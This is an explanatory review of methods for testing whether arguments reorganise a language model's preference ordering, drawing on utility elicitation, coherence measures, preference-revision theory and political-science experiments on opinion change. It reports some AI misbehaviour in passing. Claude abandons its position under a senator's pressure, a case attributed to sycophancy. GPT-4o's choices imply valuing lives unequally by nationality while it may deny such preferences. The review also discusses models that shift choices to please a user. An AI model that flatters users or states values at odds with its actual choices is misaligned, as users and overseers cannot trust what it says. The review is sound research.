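# Coherent preference reorganization as a test of genuine value shifts in language models

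## The question, and how a preference ordering is read from a model's choices

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. When researchers ask a model to choose between two described outcomes, and repeat the question for hundreds of other pairs, the choices often fit a single ranking from most to least preferred, called a *preference ordering*. If someone then argues the model out of a position, the result might be a *coherent preference reorganization*, in which choices that nobody discussed also change in the directions the new position implies, and all the choices still fit one ranking. It might instead be a *local flip*, in which the disputed answer changes but related choices don't. A test that could distinguish the two would help to show whether an argument has changed a model's values or just one of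 its replies. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run such a test from start to finish on values under conversational pressure, although most of the parts exist.

A nine-minute video, which IBTimes UK dates to 19 March 2026, shows the difficulty. In it, US senator Bernie Sanders questions Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about AI and privacy, and asks whether there should be a moratorium on AI data centres. Claude first weighs the trade-offs and favours narrower measures: strict rules on data collection, explicit consent, and a right for people to see and delete their information. Sanders objects that AI companies are spending hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent such safeguards. Claude immediately replies, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality," and goes on to call a moratorium a pragmatic response.

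This is a *stance shift*, a change in the model's answer under *conversational pressure*, which covers repeated disagreement, argument, persuasion and emotional appeal within one conversation. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) attributed the reversal to sycophancy, the well-documented tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is talking to them, and pointed out that nobody outside Sanders's team knows what instructions or earlier messages Claude had received. That diagnosis may well be right, but Sanders granted that targeted rules might be the better approach and argued only that they were not going to happen. Someone who ranks enforced rules first, a moratorium second and inaction last will switch her recommendation to the moratorium on hearing that, because her view of what Congress will do has changed, even though her ranking has not.

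So the transcript could reflect an agreeable reply with no underlying change, a changed belief about politics, or a real change in how the model ranks outcomes. Other questions could separate these. Suppose the model has to choose between a world where strict data rules are already in force and one where a moratorium is. Feasibility doesn't matter here, because both policies are already in place. The model should still pick the rules if only its belief about Congress changed, but the moratorium if its ranking changed. A changed ranking should also have shifted related choices, such as whether to pause the licensing of self-driving taxis or license them under strict safety rules. An unrelated choice, such as whether it would rather receive a kayak or a horse, should not have changed.

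### A conversation changes only the context

A model's output depends on its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) and its context (the text it is currently processing, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies). In an ordinary conversation the weights stay fixed. Sanders's objection was added to the context, and Claude's second answer came from the same weights as its first. A new chat doesn't include the objection unless a memory feature copies something over from the old one, and any copied text is also part of the context.

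A conversation can have more than a shallow effect on a model even though the weights stay fixed. Language models are built from a stack of transformer blocks, each containing an attention layer, which brings in information from the rest of the text, followed by a small neural network. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that running a block with a context gives the same output as slightly adjusting the small network's weights and running the block without the context. The adjustment is low-rank, meaning that it is made up of very few independent directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result to any position in the text and any block, including the extra connections that working models have. There the adjustment has rank one, which means it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a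 single row.

The adjustment is a way of describing the computation, and the model does not store it. Still, a context can act like a brief, reversible bit of retraining, so the fact that only the context changed does not rule out a change in values. Whether an argument ever affects a model's preferences this way is a separate, empirical question, and the 2025 generalisation leaves even the basic analysis of models trained on language for future work.

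The fixed weights are also very convenient for an experimenter. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a shift by putting the same question $x$ to a model twice, first with an empty context and then after some context $c$ has built up:

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \;\to\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $y$ is the answer and $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. The same weights produce both sides, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from $c$. Experimenters can also put each follow-up question to a separate copy of the context so that one answer cannot affect the next, which is impossible in experiments on people. Geng and colleagues apply the definition to single answers. A test for reorganization has to apply it to an entire ordering, so it first needs a way to get an ordering from a model.

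### Forced choices between described outcomes

The usual method comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety and two American universities. The paper uses 500 outcomes, each a sentence about a possible state of the world. The list is deliberately mixed and includes "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", a national carbon tax in the United States, an asteroid that devastates the Earth, a job as a fry cook at McDonald's, and the grant of Japanese citizenship to a selection of AIs.

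A prompt presents two of these to the model as option A and option B, with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with one letter and nothing else. This format is called a *forced choice*. A one-letter answer is easy to place in a ranking, unlike Claude's first reply to Sanders, with its real tradeoffs and its more targeted approach. The model does not see its earlier answers, so any consistency among them does not come from the model checking them against each other.

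("Prefer" is shorthand here, as it is in the literature. The method records which option a model picks and says nothing about whether it wants anything. In the economist's terms these are stated preferences, which come from asking, as opposed to revealed ones, which come from watching what someone does.)

A forced choice has an obvious cost: a model with no preference must still name a letter. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, a choice between \$3,000 and a car, it picked option A, and it picked A again after they had swapped the two. With \$10,000 on offer it took the money in both orders, and with \$1,000 it took the car in both. They read the constant A as the model's way of expressing indifference when a tie is not available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same habit with the letter B. So they ask every question in both orders and average, which turns a constant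 A into 50–50, and the rankings that they fitted to averaged answers predicted unseen choices markedly better. (That improvement would also appear if the habit were a plain bias towards one letter that swamps weak preferences and leaves strong ones alone. It supports the averaging more firmly than it supports the interpretation.)

Asking in both orders matters even more when comparing a model's preferences before and after an argument. If the argument moves the model from a mild preference to indifference, an experimenter who asks in only one order may see a complete reversal, even though the preference changed only slightly.

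The next step is to turn the model's letter answers into probabilities. For most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues gave the model each prompt ten times at temperature 1, which leaves its ordinary randomness in place, and counted how often it chose each option. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses the same method on a smaller scale. Its 144 scenarios about education form 10,296 pairs, and ten queries for each pair make 102,960 calls to the model. If the model picks $x$ over $y$ in seven of the ten queries, the estimate of $P(x \succ y)$, the probability that it prefers $x$ to $y$, is 0.7. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, which requires access to those probabilities.

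With 500 outcomes, asking about everything becomes expensive. There are 124,750 pairs, and ten samples of each in both orders would come to about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues therefore choose their pairs as they go:

1. They draw a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, query those, and fit a first ranking.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they look for ones whose two outcomes have similar estimated values and have had few comparisons so far.
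3. They put a batch of those to the model, refit the ranking with the new answers, and go back to the second step.

With the same number of queries, this was more accurate than choosing pairs at random. *Pre-training interventions* uses only 12,500 comparisons for its own 500 items, about a tenth of all possible pairs.

An adaptive procedure that runs once before an argument and once after it will pick different pairs each time, so some of the apparent change between the two orderings will come from the pairs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* deals with a similar problem when it compares models with each other. It draws 1,000 random resamples of the items, gives every model the same resampled pairs, and refits each time, which shows how much a score varies by chance. The same method would work for comparing one model in two contexts.

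### From choices to fitted utilities

To turn the probabilities into a ranking while allowing for noise in the choices, Mazeika and colleagues use a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assigns each outcome $x$ a *utility*, a number for how highly the language model ranks it. This number varies a little from one question to the next, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. In each comparison, the language model is assumed to choose the outcome with the higher utility drawn for that question.

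If the draws for $x$ and $y$ are independent, their difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_x - \mu_y$ and variance $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$. Outcome $x$ wins whenever the difference is above zero, and so

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Take two outcomes with means 1 apart and variances of 1. The fraction is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and $\Phi(0.71)$ is about 0.76, so the model should pick $x$ roughly three times in four. If the means are equal the answer is 0.5, whatever the variances. Fitting runs this backwards: a computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the choice frequencies that the experimenter actually observed. The resulting means are the *fitted utilities*.

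Now add a third outcome $z$, with the same variance and a mean 1 below that of $y$. The formula gives 0.76 for $y$ over $z$ and $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, about 0.92, for $x$ over $z$. The second figure follows from the comparisons of $x$ with $y$ and $y$ with $z$, so the experimenter can check it by asking the model to choose between $x$ and $z$.

The formula cannot fit circular preferences. $P(x \succ y)$ is above one half exactly when $\mu_x > \mu_y$. If a model mostly picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, matching all three preferences would require $\mu_x > \mu_y > \mu_z > \mu_x$, which is impossible. The quality of the fit therefore measures *coherence*, the degree to which one ordering can explain a set of choices.

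Adding 5 to every mean changes no probability, and neither does doubling every mean and standard deviation. A fitted utility of 1.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and utilities fitted before and after an argument need a common scale before they can be subtracted. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* sets every $\sigma$ to 1, which fixes the unit and shortens the formula to $\Phi((\mu_x - \mu_y)/\sqrt{2})$, but assumes that the model is equally noisy about every option.

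### Three measures of coherence

*Decisiveness* is how far a model's choice frequencies are from 50–50 after averaging them over both orders of the options. A model that always answers A therefore scores 0. On the scale in *Pre-training interventions*, 0 means a model is ambivalent throughout and 1 means it has consistent, stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, which means having some preference about every pair, but they note that a model could be very sure about each pair and still have arranged its preferences at random.

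The rate of *preference cycles* detects that. A cycle is a set of three choices that no ordering allows: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Mazeika and colleagues draw triples of outcomes at random and compute the probability that the model's choices form a cycle. For comparison, a model that flipped a coin for every pair would have a rate of 25%, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles.

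Accuracy on *held-out pairs* is the most demanding of these measures. The experimenter sets some pairs aside, fits the utilities to the rest, and asks whether the fitted utilities predict the model's choice on the pairs it left out. A prediction counts as right if the outcome with the higher mean is the one that the model picks more often. Coin-flipping would score about 50%. (Because only the sign of the difference counts, this measure takes no notice of whether the model picked the favourite in 55% of samples or in 99%.)

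If a model scores high on all three measures, a single ordering summarizes its choices well. Researchers disagree about whether such an ordering actually underlies the choices. For example, *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports that a model can make choices on 21 pairs without producing a cycle and still fail a stricter test.

### The results of 2025

Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 23 models, 18 with publicly available weights and five proprietary. They compared each measure with the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used as a rough gauge of capability. Models with higher scores were more decisive, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better. The cycle rate fell steeply as scores rose, to under 1% for the largest models.

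They also tested whether the utilities behave as decision theory requires. The utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing, should equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The gap between the lottery's utility and this average was smaller in larger models. This was also true when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to supply them, so that the utility of "a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028" came out close to the average over the individual candidates. They then wrote 20 small scenarios in which one starting point makes a good ending more likely than another does. Larger models' utilities for the starting points were closer to what their utilities for the endings implied. This pattern disappeared when they replaced the realistic probabilities with absurd ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

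This bears on the Sanders exchange. In these models, the utility of one thing depends partly on the model's beliefs about cause and effect, so new information could change how the model ranks a policy without changing how it ranks final results.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared models' choices between pairs of options with their written answers to open questions. They asked, for example, which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. It was in more than 60% of cases for the largest models, and in 36.6% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The agreement for the largest models is substantial, but even they named something other than their top-ranked option in a sizeable share of free answers, without any pressure to do so.

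In their most quoted finding, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked the model to choose between outcomes that involved different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve of the form $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ for each country, where $N$ is the number of lives, and calculated exchange rates from the curves. They note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. If a model's statements and choices can differ this much before it has heard any argument, its announcement that it has changed its mind is weak evidence about its preference ordering.

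Those figures come from 2024 models, but the basic result has held up well in later ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the elicitation in June 2026 on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with separate sets of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and subject, held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and never fell below 0.889, and the preferences passed the checks for cycles.

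The lowest average, 0.921, was for policies, the subject Sanders was arguing about. The fitted ranking still gets only about one held-out pair in thirteen wrong there. These errors occur even when nobody has argued with the model, so researchers studying pressure would have to subtract them before calling any surprising choice a shift.

### A model at rest

All of these results describe models that nobody is trying to persuade. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities survive superficial changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, and replaced A and B with other labels. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. They also placed the questions after long logs from SWE-bench, a collection of software-repair tasks, and the utilities of seven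 outcomes hardly moved as they revealed more of the log. This was their only test of accumulating context, and the logs were computer code unrelated to any of the outcomes. It shows that length alone has little effect on the utilities, but it doesn't test how a page of argument would affect them.

One experiment does concern changes of preference. The researchers took pairs of outcomes, wrote descriptions of a future in which the model's preference between the two has reversed, and elicited utilities for those descriptions. Larger models gave lower marks to reversals of their stronger preferences. This measures how a model at rest rates a reversal that it reads about. Its actual preferences stayed where they were throughout, and Mazeika and colleagues say plainly that the result does not show present-day models resisting changes to their values. (They did change one small model's preferences,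 but by retraining it, which alters the weights.)

Checking whether a model's coherence score drops after an argument would also not be enough to tell whether the model had reorganized its preferences or only reversed one choice. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, and any given pair belongs to 498 of them. If an argument reverses only that pair, it can create at most 498 new cycles, or about 0.002% of all triples. A cycle rate that started under 1% would almost certainly stay there, and accuracy on held-out pairs from across the whole list would barely change. A model that had reorganized its entire ordering would score just as well. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking whether the choices close to the disputed one moved the way the new stance implies, which requires some account of which preferences are connected.

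## Theories of how one changed preference alters others

Political scientists have long studied how a change in one of a voter's opinions affects the others. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, distinguished two ways in which a person's opinions can be connected. *Static constraint* is how well one opinion predicts the others. For example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes a sharply progressive income tax. *Dynamic constraint* is the probability that a change in one opinion will require, from the person's own point of view, compensating changes in others.

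The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' existing preferences are evidence of something like static constraint. The match is loose because Converse measured constraint as an average across many people, while a fitted utility describes one model. A coherent reorganization would be a case of dynamic constraint, which needs separate evidence.

Even strong dynamic constraint may not determine which opinion changes. Converse imagines a voter who strongly favours a policy, likes a party, and is glad that the party backs the policy. Then the party turns against the policy. She can resolve the conflict by thinking less of the party or by changing her mind about the policy. The opinion she is more likely to keep is, in Converse's terms, the more *central* one. If she thinks less of the party, an experimenter who asked her only about the policy might conclude that the news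 had changed nothing.

Converse argues that logic accounts for few of the connections between people's opinions. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance, yet he reports that Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be keener on tax cuts. More often, a few creative thinkers assemble opinions into "packages", and everyone else learns which opinions go together, often without learning why. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they have presumably absorbed many of the same packages.

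### The smallest change that restores consistency

Philosophers who study preference revision start with one changed preference and ask what else must change. Hansson's *Changes in Preference* (1995) uses *revision* to mean acquiring a preference, such as A over B. As Grüne-Yanoff (2011) describes Hansson's rule in *Preference change and conservatism*, the new set of preferences must include the acquired preference, be consistent, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the old set.

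Grüne-Yanoff's example is a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the Afghan and Chinese menus again, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If she kept her other two preferences she would have a cycle. Three orderings contain the new preference and avoid the cycle:

| New ordering | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
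| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Hansson's rule excludes the last one but does not select between the other two, so the diner is in much the same position as Converse's voter.

The count generalizes to any two options with $k$ others ranked between them. If someone reverses her preference between the two, each of the $k$ options forms a cycle with them and requires at least one more reversal, so the smallest consistent change reverses $k+1$ comparisons. Alechina, Liu and Logan prove the matching result for giving up a preference in *Efficient minimal preference change*. In their example, Alice ranks apples above pears, pears above oranges and oranges above bananas, and then learns that bananas are much healthier than apples. Before she can consistently prefer bananas to apples, she has to drop the opposite preference and at least two others.

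The smallest change to a ranking that reverses the preference between two options affects only comparisons involving at least one of them, so the other options keep their order relative to each other. In a list of 500 outcomes, even moving the top outcome below the bottom one reverses only 499 comparisons, or 0.4% of all pairs.

When the two options are neighbours in the ranking, $k$ is zero and no other preference has to change. For example, someone who ranks a moratorium on data centres just below enforced data rules can come to prefer the moratorium and keep all her other preferences. This would be a local flip, but also a complete and consistent revision. A local flip between options that are further apart leaves cycles in the preferences.

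Grüne-Yanoff defends a *principle of conservatism*, which favors small revisions because a person is justified in keeping a preference until she has reason to drop it. Working out and making changes takes effort, old preferences preserve the results of reasoning she may have forgotten, and her plans and sense of identity depend on some stability. Alechina and colleagues provide some mathematical support for the point about effort. They give a fast procedure for removing one preference with the least disruption, but show that removing a set of preferences is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known and probably none exists. These reasons suit people with limited attention and long-term plans, but it is less clear how far they apply to a chatbot in the middle of one conversation.

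### Preferences built from properties

Counting reversals ignores what the options are like, a weakness Grüne-Yanoff himself points out. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, then a diner who comes to rank Chinese above Afghan may have grounds to rank it above Bangladeshi as well. He takes this to favour the full reversal in the last row of the table. The shared chef doesn't seem to justify that much change, since the middle row already ranks Chinese above both and keeps the other two in their old order. But it does give a reason for one reversal to bring about another particular one, which counting does not.

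Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, build a whole theory on such reasons. A *property* is a characteristic that an option either has or lacks. At any time a person attends to some set $M$ of properties, which the theory calls *motivationally salient*, and a *weighing relation* ranks combinations of properties against each other. She prefers one option to another when the salient properties of the first outrank those of the second:

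$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \geq \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

Here $x \succsim_M y$ means that she likes $x$ at least as much as $y$ while she attends to the properties in $M$, and $\geq$ is the weighing relation.

Their illustration uses four cakes, each either sweet or unsweet and either healthy or unhealthy. The weighing relation ranks the combination of sweet and healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. Someone who thinks only about sweetness prefers either sweet cake to either unsweet one and is otherwise indifferent. If health becomes salient too, her preferences change for three of the six pairs of cakes, each time in favour of the healthy cake. She now prefers the healthy sweet cake to the unhealthy sweet one, the healthy unsweet cake to the unhealthy unsweet one, and the healthy unsweet cake to the unhealthy sweet one.

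Dietrich and List take as an axiom that a newly salient property cannot alter the preference between two options that both lack it. For example, if healthiness becomes salient to someone choosing among two healthy and two unhealthy cakes, her preference between the two unhealthy ones must stay the same. A stronger axiom would also fix her preference between the two healthy cakes, but Dietrich and List generally don't insist on it, because attending to one property may change how much another matters. Pairs in which both options lack the property are therefore better experimental controls than pairs in which both have it.

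In Dietrich and List's theory, preferences change when attention moves from some properties to others, while the weighing relation stays fixed. They contrast this with a model by de Jongh and Liu, in which a change of preference requires a new order of priority among the properties. Both mechanisms produce a shift that follows a property across many options (statistically, a changed coefficient on that property), and both can loosely be called *reweighting*.

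Reweighting and minimal revision differ most clearly in their predictions about pairs that contain neither of the disputed options. For example, a model persuaded to support the data-centre moratorium might be expected to favour pausing the licensing of self-driving taxis too. Reweighting predicts this if the argument made the model care more about halting a technology until the law catches up, since both pauses have that property. Minimal revision never requires the choice between the two taxi policies to change, wherever they are ranked. The theories also differ in how many comparisons could change. If 50 of 500 outcomes have the property, reweighting could alter any of the 22,500 comparisons between an outcome with it and one without it.

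Reweighting is also easy to fit after the fact, because a researcher with enough candidate properties could find one to match almost any set of changed answers. Dietrich and List reply that the theory becomes testable once someone commits to a hypothesis about which properties can be salient, which contexts make them salient, or how the person weighs them. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can have no more than eight levels of preference. In a conversation experiment, researchers could make a similar commitment by naming the property, and the choices it should affect, before the argument starts.

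Those connections also have to be the subject's own. The Niskanen Center, introducing an interview with belief systems researcher Mark Brandt, reports his finding that beliefs that go together across society don't necessarily go together in one person's mind, and that the person's own connections better predict how their opinions will change. An experimenter who assumed that a model's preferences are linked the way American party platforms are might miss a real reorganization that followed different links.

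### Experiments on changing one opinion

Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested whether changing a person's opinion on one issue changes their opinions on others. They gave randomly chosen participants information that bears directly on issue A but not on issue B, then asked about both. If only the opinion on A changes, the effect did not pass through a belief system that connects the two. If both change, Coppock and Green say no firm conclusion follows, because the information may have affected each opinion separately.

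Coppock and Green's main study used opinion pieces from national newspapers and magazines. Each argued for a libertarian position on one topic: transport infrastructure (Amtrak, the national passenger railway), a flat tax, veterans' health care, or the regulation of Wall Street. Participants read one piece or none, then answered four questions on every topic. The study was run on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, a panel from the survey company Lucid, and an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. Effects are in standard deviations.

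| Sample | Participants | Average correlation between answers on different topics | Effect on the article's own topic | Effect on the other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 |

Of the 48 effects on the articles' own topics, 39 were statistically significant. Of the 144 effects on other topics, nine were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Pooled over the three samples, the spread to other topics was −1.7% of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. (The article printed this as 1.4%; the corrected figure is from *Errata*, a list of corrections that leaves the article's conclusions unchanged.) In follow-up interviews a month later, the direct effects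 were somewhat smaller but still present, and opinions on the other topics still had not changed.

The elite sample is the most instructive comparison for language models. Its members' opinions on different topics were much more strongly correlated than the public's, but a change in one opinion still had almost no effect on the rest. So even if a language model's preferences are highly coherent before any of them changes, we can't infer from that how a change in one will affect the others.

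The topics may have been too far apart for a change in one opinion to affect the others. The four articles share a complaint about wasteful government, but a reader can agree that Amtrak wastes money without drawing any conclusion about banks. Coppock and Green expect changes to spread more between closely linked opinions, and they tested two cases with closer links.

In one experiment, researchers asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For half of the participants, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". This wording raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale but had no clear effect on answers to four later questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer. In a replication with nearly 3,000 people, answers to one of the four questions shifted slightly in the opposite direction,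 with those who saw the religious wording less willing to excuse officials from issuing marriage licences on religious grounds. This experiment is weaker evidence than the newspaper experiment because the two groups answered different questions. Someone can think that religious employers have a right that other employers lack without having changed her mind about anything.

The other case repeated an experiment by Trump and White on income inequality. A graph with a stretched vertical axis made the rise in US inequality look dramatic, and the share of people who believed that inequality had increased went up by 26 percentage points in the original study and 23 in the replication. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the replication, and neither drop was statistically significant. One objection to all such experiments is that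 people with the most tightly connected opinions are the hardest to persuade, so researchers never see how their other opinions would have changed. This result partly answers that objection, because a large group changed its belief and the expected consequence was still small or absent.

Coppock and Green mention an exception, a 2016 study by Broockman and Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. But the experimental evidence for dynamic constraint seems to be generally regarded as weak. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* also describes it that way, for elites as well as the public, and suggests "cognitive intractability" as one explanation.

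### Does spread show that a change is sincere?

The people who read about the flat tax and still held a new opinion a month later had changed their minds by any ordinary standard, and nobody was pressing them to maintain it. Their other opinions did not change. A test that counted a change as genuine only if it spread to other opinions would reject most of the changes in these experiments. So when a model's stance shifts but its other choices do not, this is weak evidence that the shift was insincere.

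Under minimal revision, a narrow change can be consistent if the two options were adjacent in the ranking. Reweighting also allows a narrow change when very few of the options have the property that now matters. People also sometimes accept inconsistency knowingly. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) found this in a nontrivial share of those who report ideologically inconsistent preferences, and interprets it as pragmatism.

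The same work also shows why a wide change in preferences may not be genuine. In an experiment on question order, reminding people of ideological norms before asking about policies made their answers fit those norms better. Some of the constraint that surveys record is therefore conformity, and a person who knows which opinions go together can express the whole set when prompted. A model playing a character may be able to do so more thoroughly.

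Coppock and Green produced a similar effect by pointing out a contradiction. They selected participants who said they wanted a smaller government with fewer services but also more federal spending on education. They told half of these people about the mismatch and asked the education question again. When then asked about five other areas of spending, that half favoured less spending than the rest did, by 0.17 points on a scale from −1 to 1 and by 0.15 in a replication. They may have thought the matter through or disliked being caught in a contradiction, and their answers would look the same either way. Coppock and Green suspect that regular criticism of this kind is how political elites come to hold consistent opinions.

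Sometimes questions alone change people's answers. Converse describes an experiment in which McGuire scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire and never told the students that they were connected. A week later, the students' answers were more consistent. With a language model, asking each follow-up question in a separate copy of the conversation prevents one question from affecting the answer to another.

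Using separate copies does not remove the user's influence, however. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2015) allows the salient properties to include facts about the context of a choice as well as about the options. One such property could be "the person I am talking to would approve of this". A model that gave weight to it would shift many choices together in a consistent direction, including choices that nobody had discussed. If the user's opinions all favored the same choices as her argument, the model's choices would be indistinguishable from those of a model that the argument had convinced.

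To distinguish a model that is persuaded by a user's argument from one that is trying to please her, an experimenter would need choices where the argument supports one option and the user prefers another. Suppose a user argues for a moratorium on data centres because regulation always arrives too late, and earlier mentioned that she can't wait for self-driving taxis. A model persuaded by her argument should now be more inclined to pause licences for these taxis, while one trying to please her should be more inclined to grant them.

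## Whether a model's choices follow one ordering or several

Testing whether a model's preferences have reorganized assumes that they follow an ordering. Mazeika and colleagues found that one ranking predicts most of a model's choices, and their method treats deviations from that ranking as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the deviations have a pattern. In their view, a model behaves as if it had several internally consistent rankings and used different ones for different answers.

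Seven models with publicly available weights made forced choices in four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks have correct answers. They ask which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two ask which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway self-driving car should sacrifice. The people come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected human answers to the same dilemmas. Each task presented every model with all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

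### Strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose a model picks $x$ over $y$ in 80% of samples and $y$ over $z$ in 70%. If one ranking lies behind both figures, $x$ is further from $z$ than it is from $y$, so the model should pick $x$ over $z$ at least 80% of the time. This requirement is *strong stochastic transitivity*:

$$P(x \succ z) \ \geq\ \max\{P(x \succ y),\ P(y \succ z)\} \quad \text{whenever both are at least } \tfrac{1}{2}$$

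The three evenly spaced outcomes in the earlier Thurstonian example satisfy it, with probabilities of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.92.

To measure violations, Chawla and colleagues order the items by how often each one wins against all the others. For every triple $x, y, z$ in that order, they compute how far $P(x \succ z)$ falls below the larger of $P(x \succ y)$ and $P(y \succ z)$, counting zero if it doesn't, and average the results. Sampling noise alone would produce some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fit a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice probability, requiring only that a larger gap never lowers the probability. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve and compare the simulated shortfalls with the observed one.

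In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than a single ordering would produce. Mixing four wordings and two orders could have caused this, but the excess remained when the analysis was repeated within each of the eight conditions. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it would also sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

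Their conclusion that no single ordering can explain the violations, whatever the noise, is a little too strong. Their simulation uses an item's average win rate in place of its underlying score, based on an approximation that works best when the scores are close together. The argument also assumes that the noise is the same for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each outcome. Take three outcomes with means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The Thurstonian formula gives a probability of 0.84 for choosing the first over the second, 0.63 for the second over the third, and only 0.75 for the first over the third. Strong stochastic transitivity fails even though there is one ordering, because the model's valuation of the third outcome varies much more.

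Unequal noise can't explain a cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, though, because the Thurstonian formula rules out cycles whatever the variances are. So cycles are better evidence against a single ordering than the average shortfall, which also counts triples that have a clear order but the wrong probabilities.

### A mixture of orderings

The alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose starts from the *Bradley–Terry model*, a close relative of the Thurstonian one. Each item has a score $\theta$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is $e^{\theta_x}/(e^{\theta_x}+e^{\theta_y})$. They make two additions. A model sometimes answers at random, as if it had tossed a coin, and it has up to five sets of scores, of which it uses one for each answer:

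$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{xk}}}{e^{\theta_{xk}} + e^{\theta_{yk}}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of answers that come from ordering $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is how often the model chooses at random while using that ordering. Such a mixture can produce cycles for the same reason that majority voting can. Three voters may each have a consistent ranking while their majority preferences form a cycle.

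The reported number of orderings is an effective number, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of ordering $k$. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a split of 90% and 10% counts as about 1.4.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
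| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

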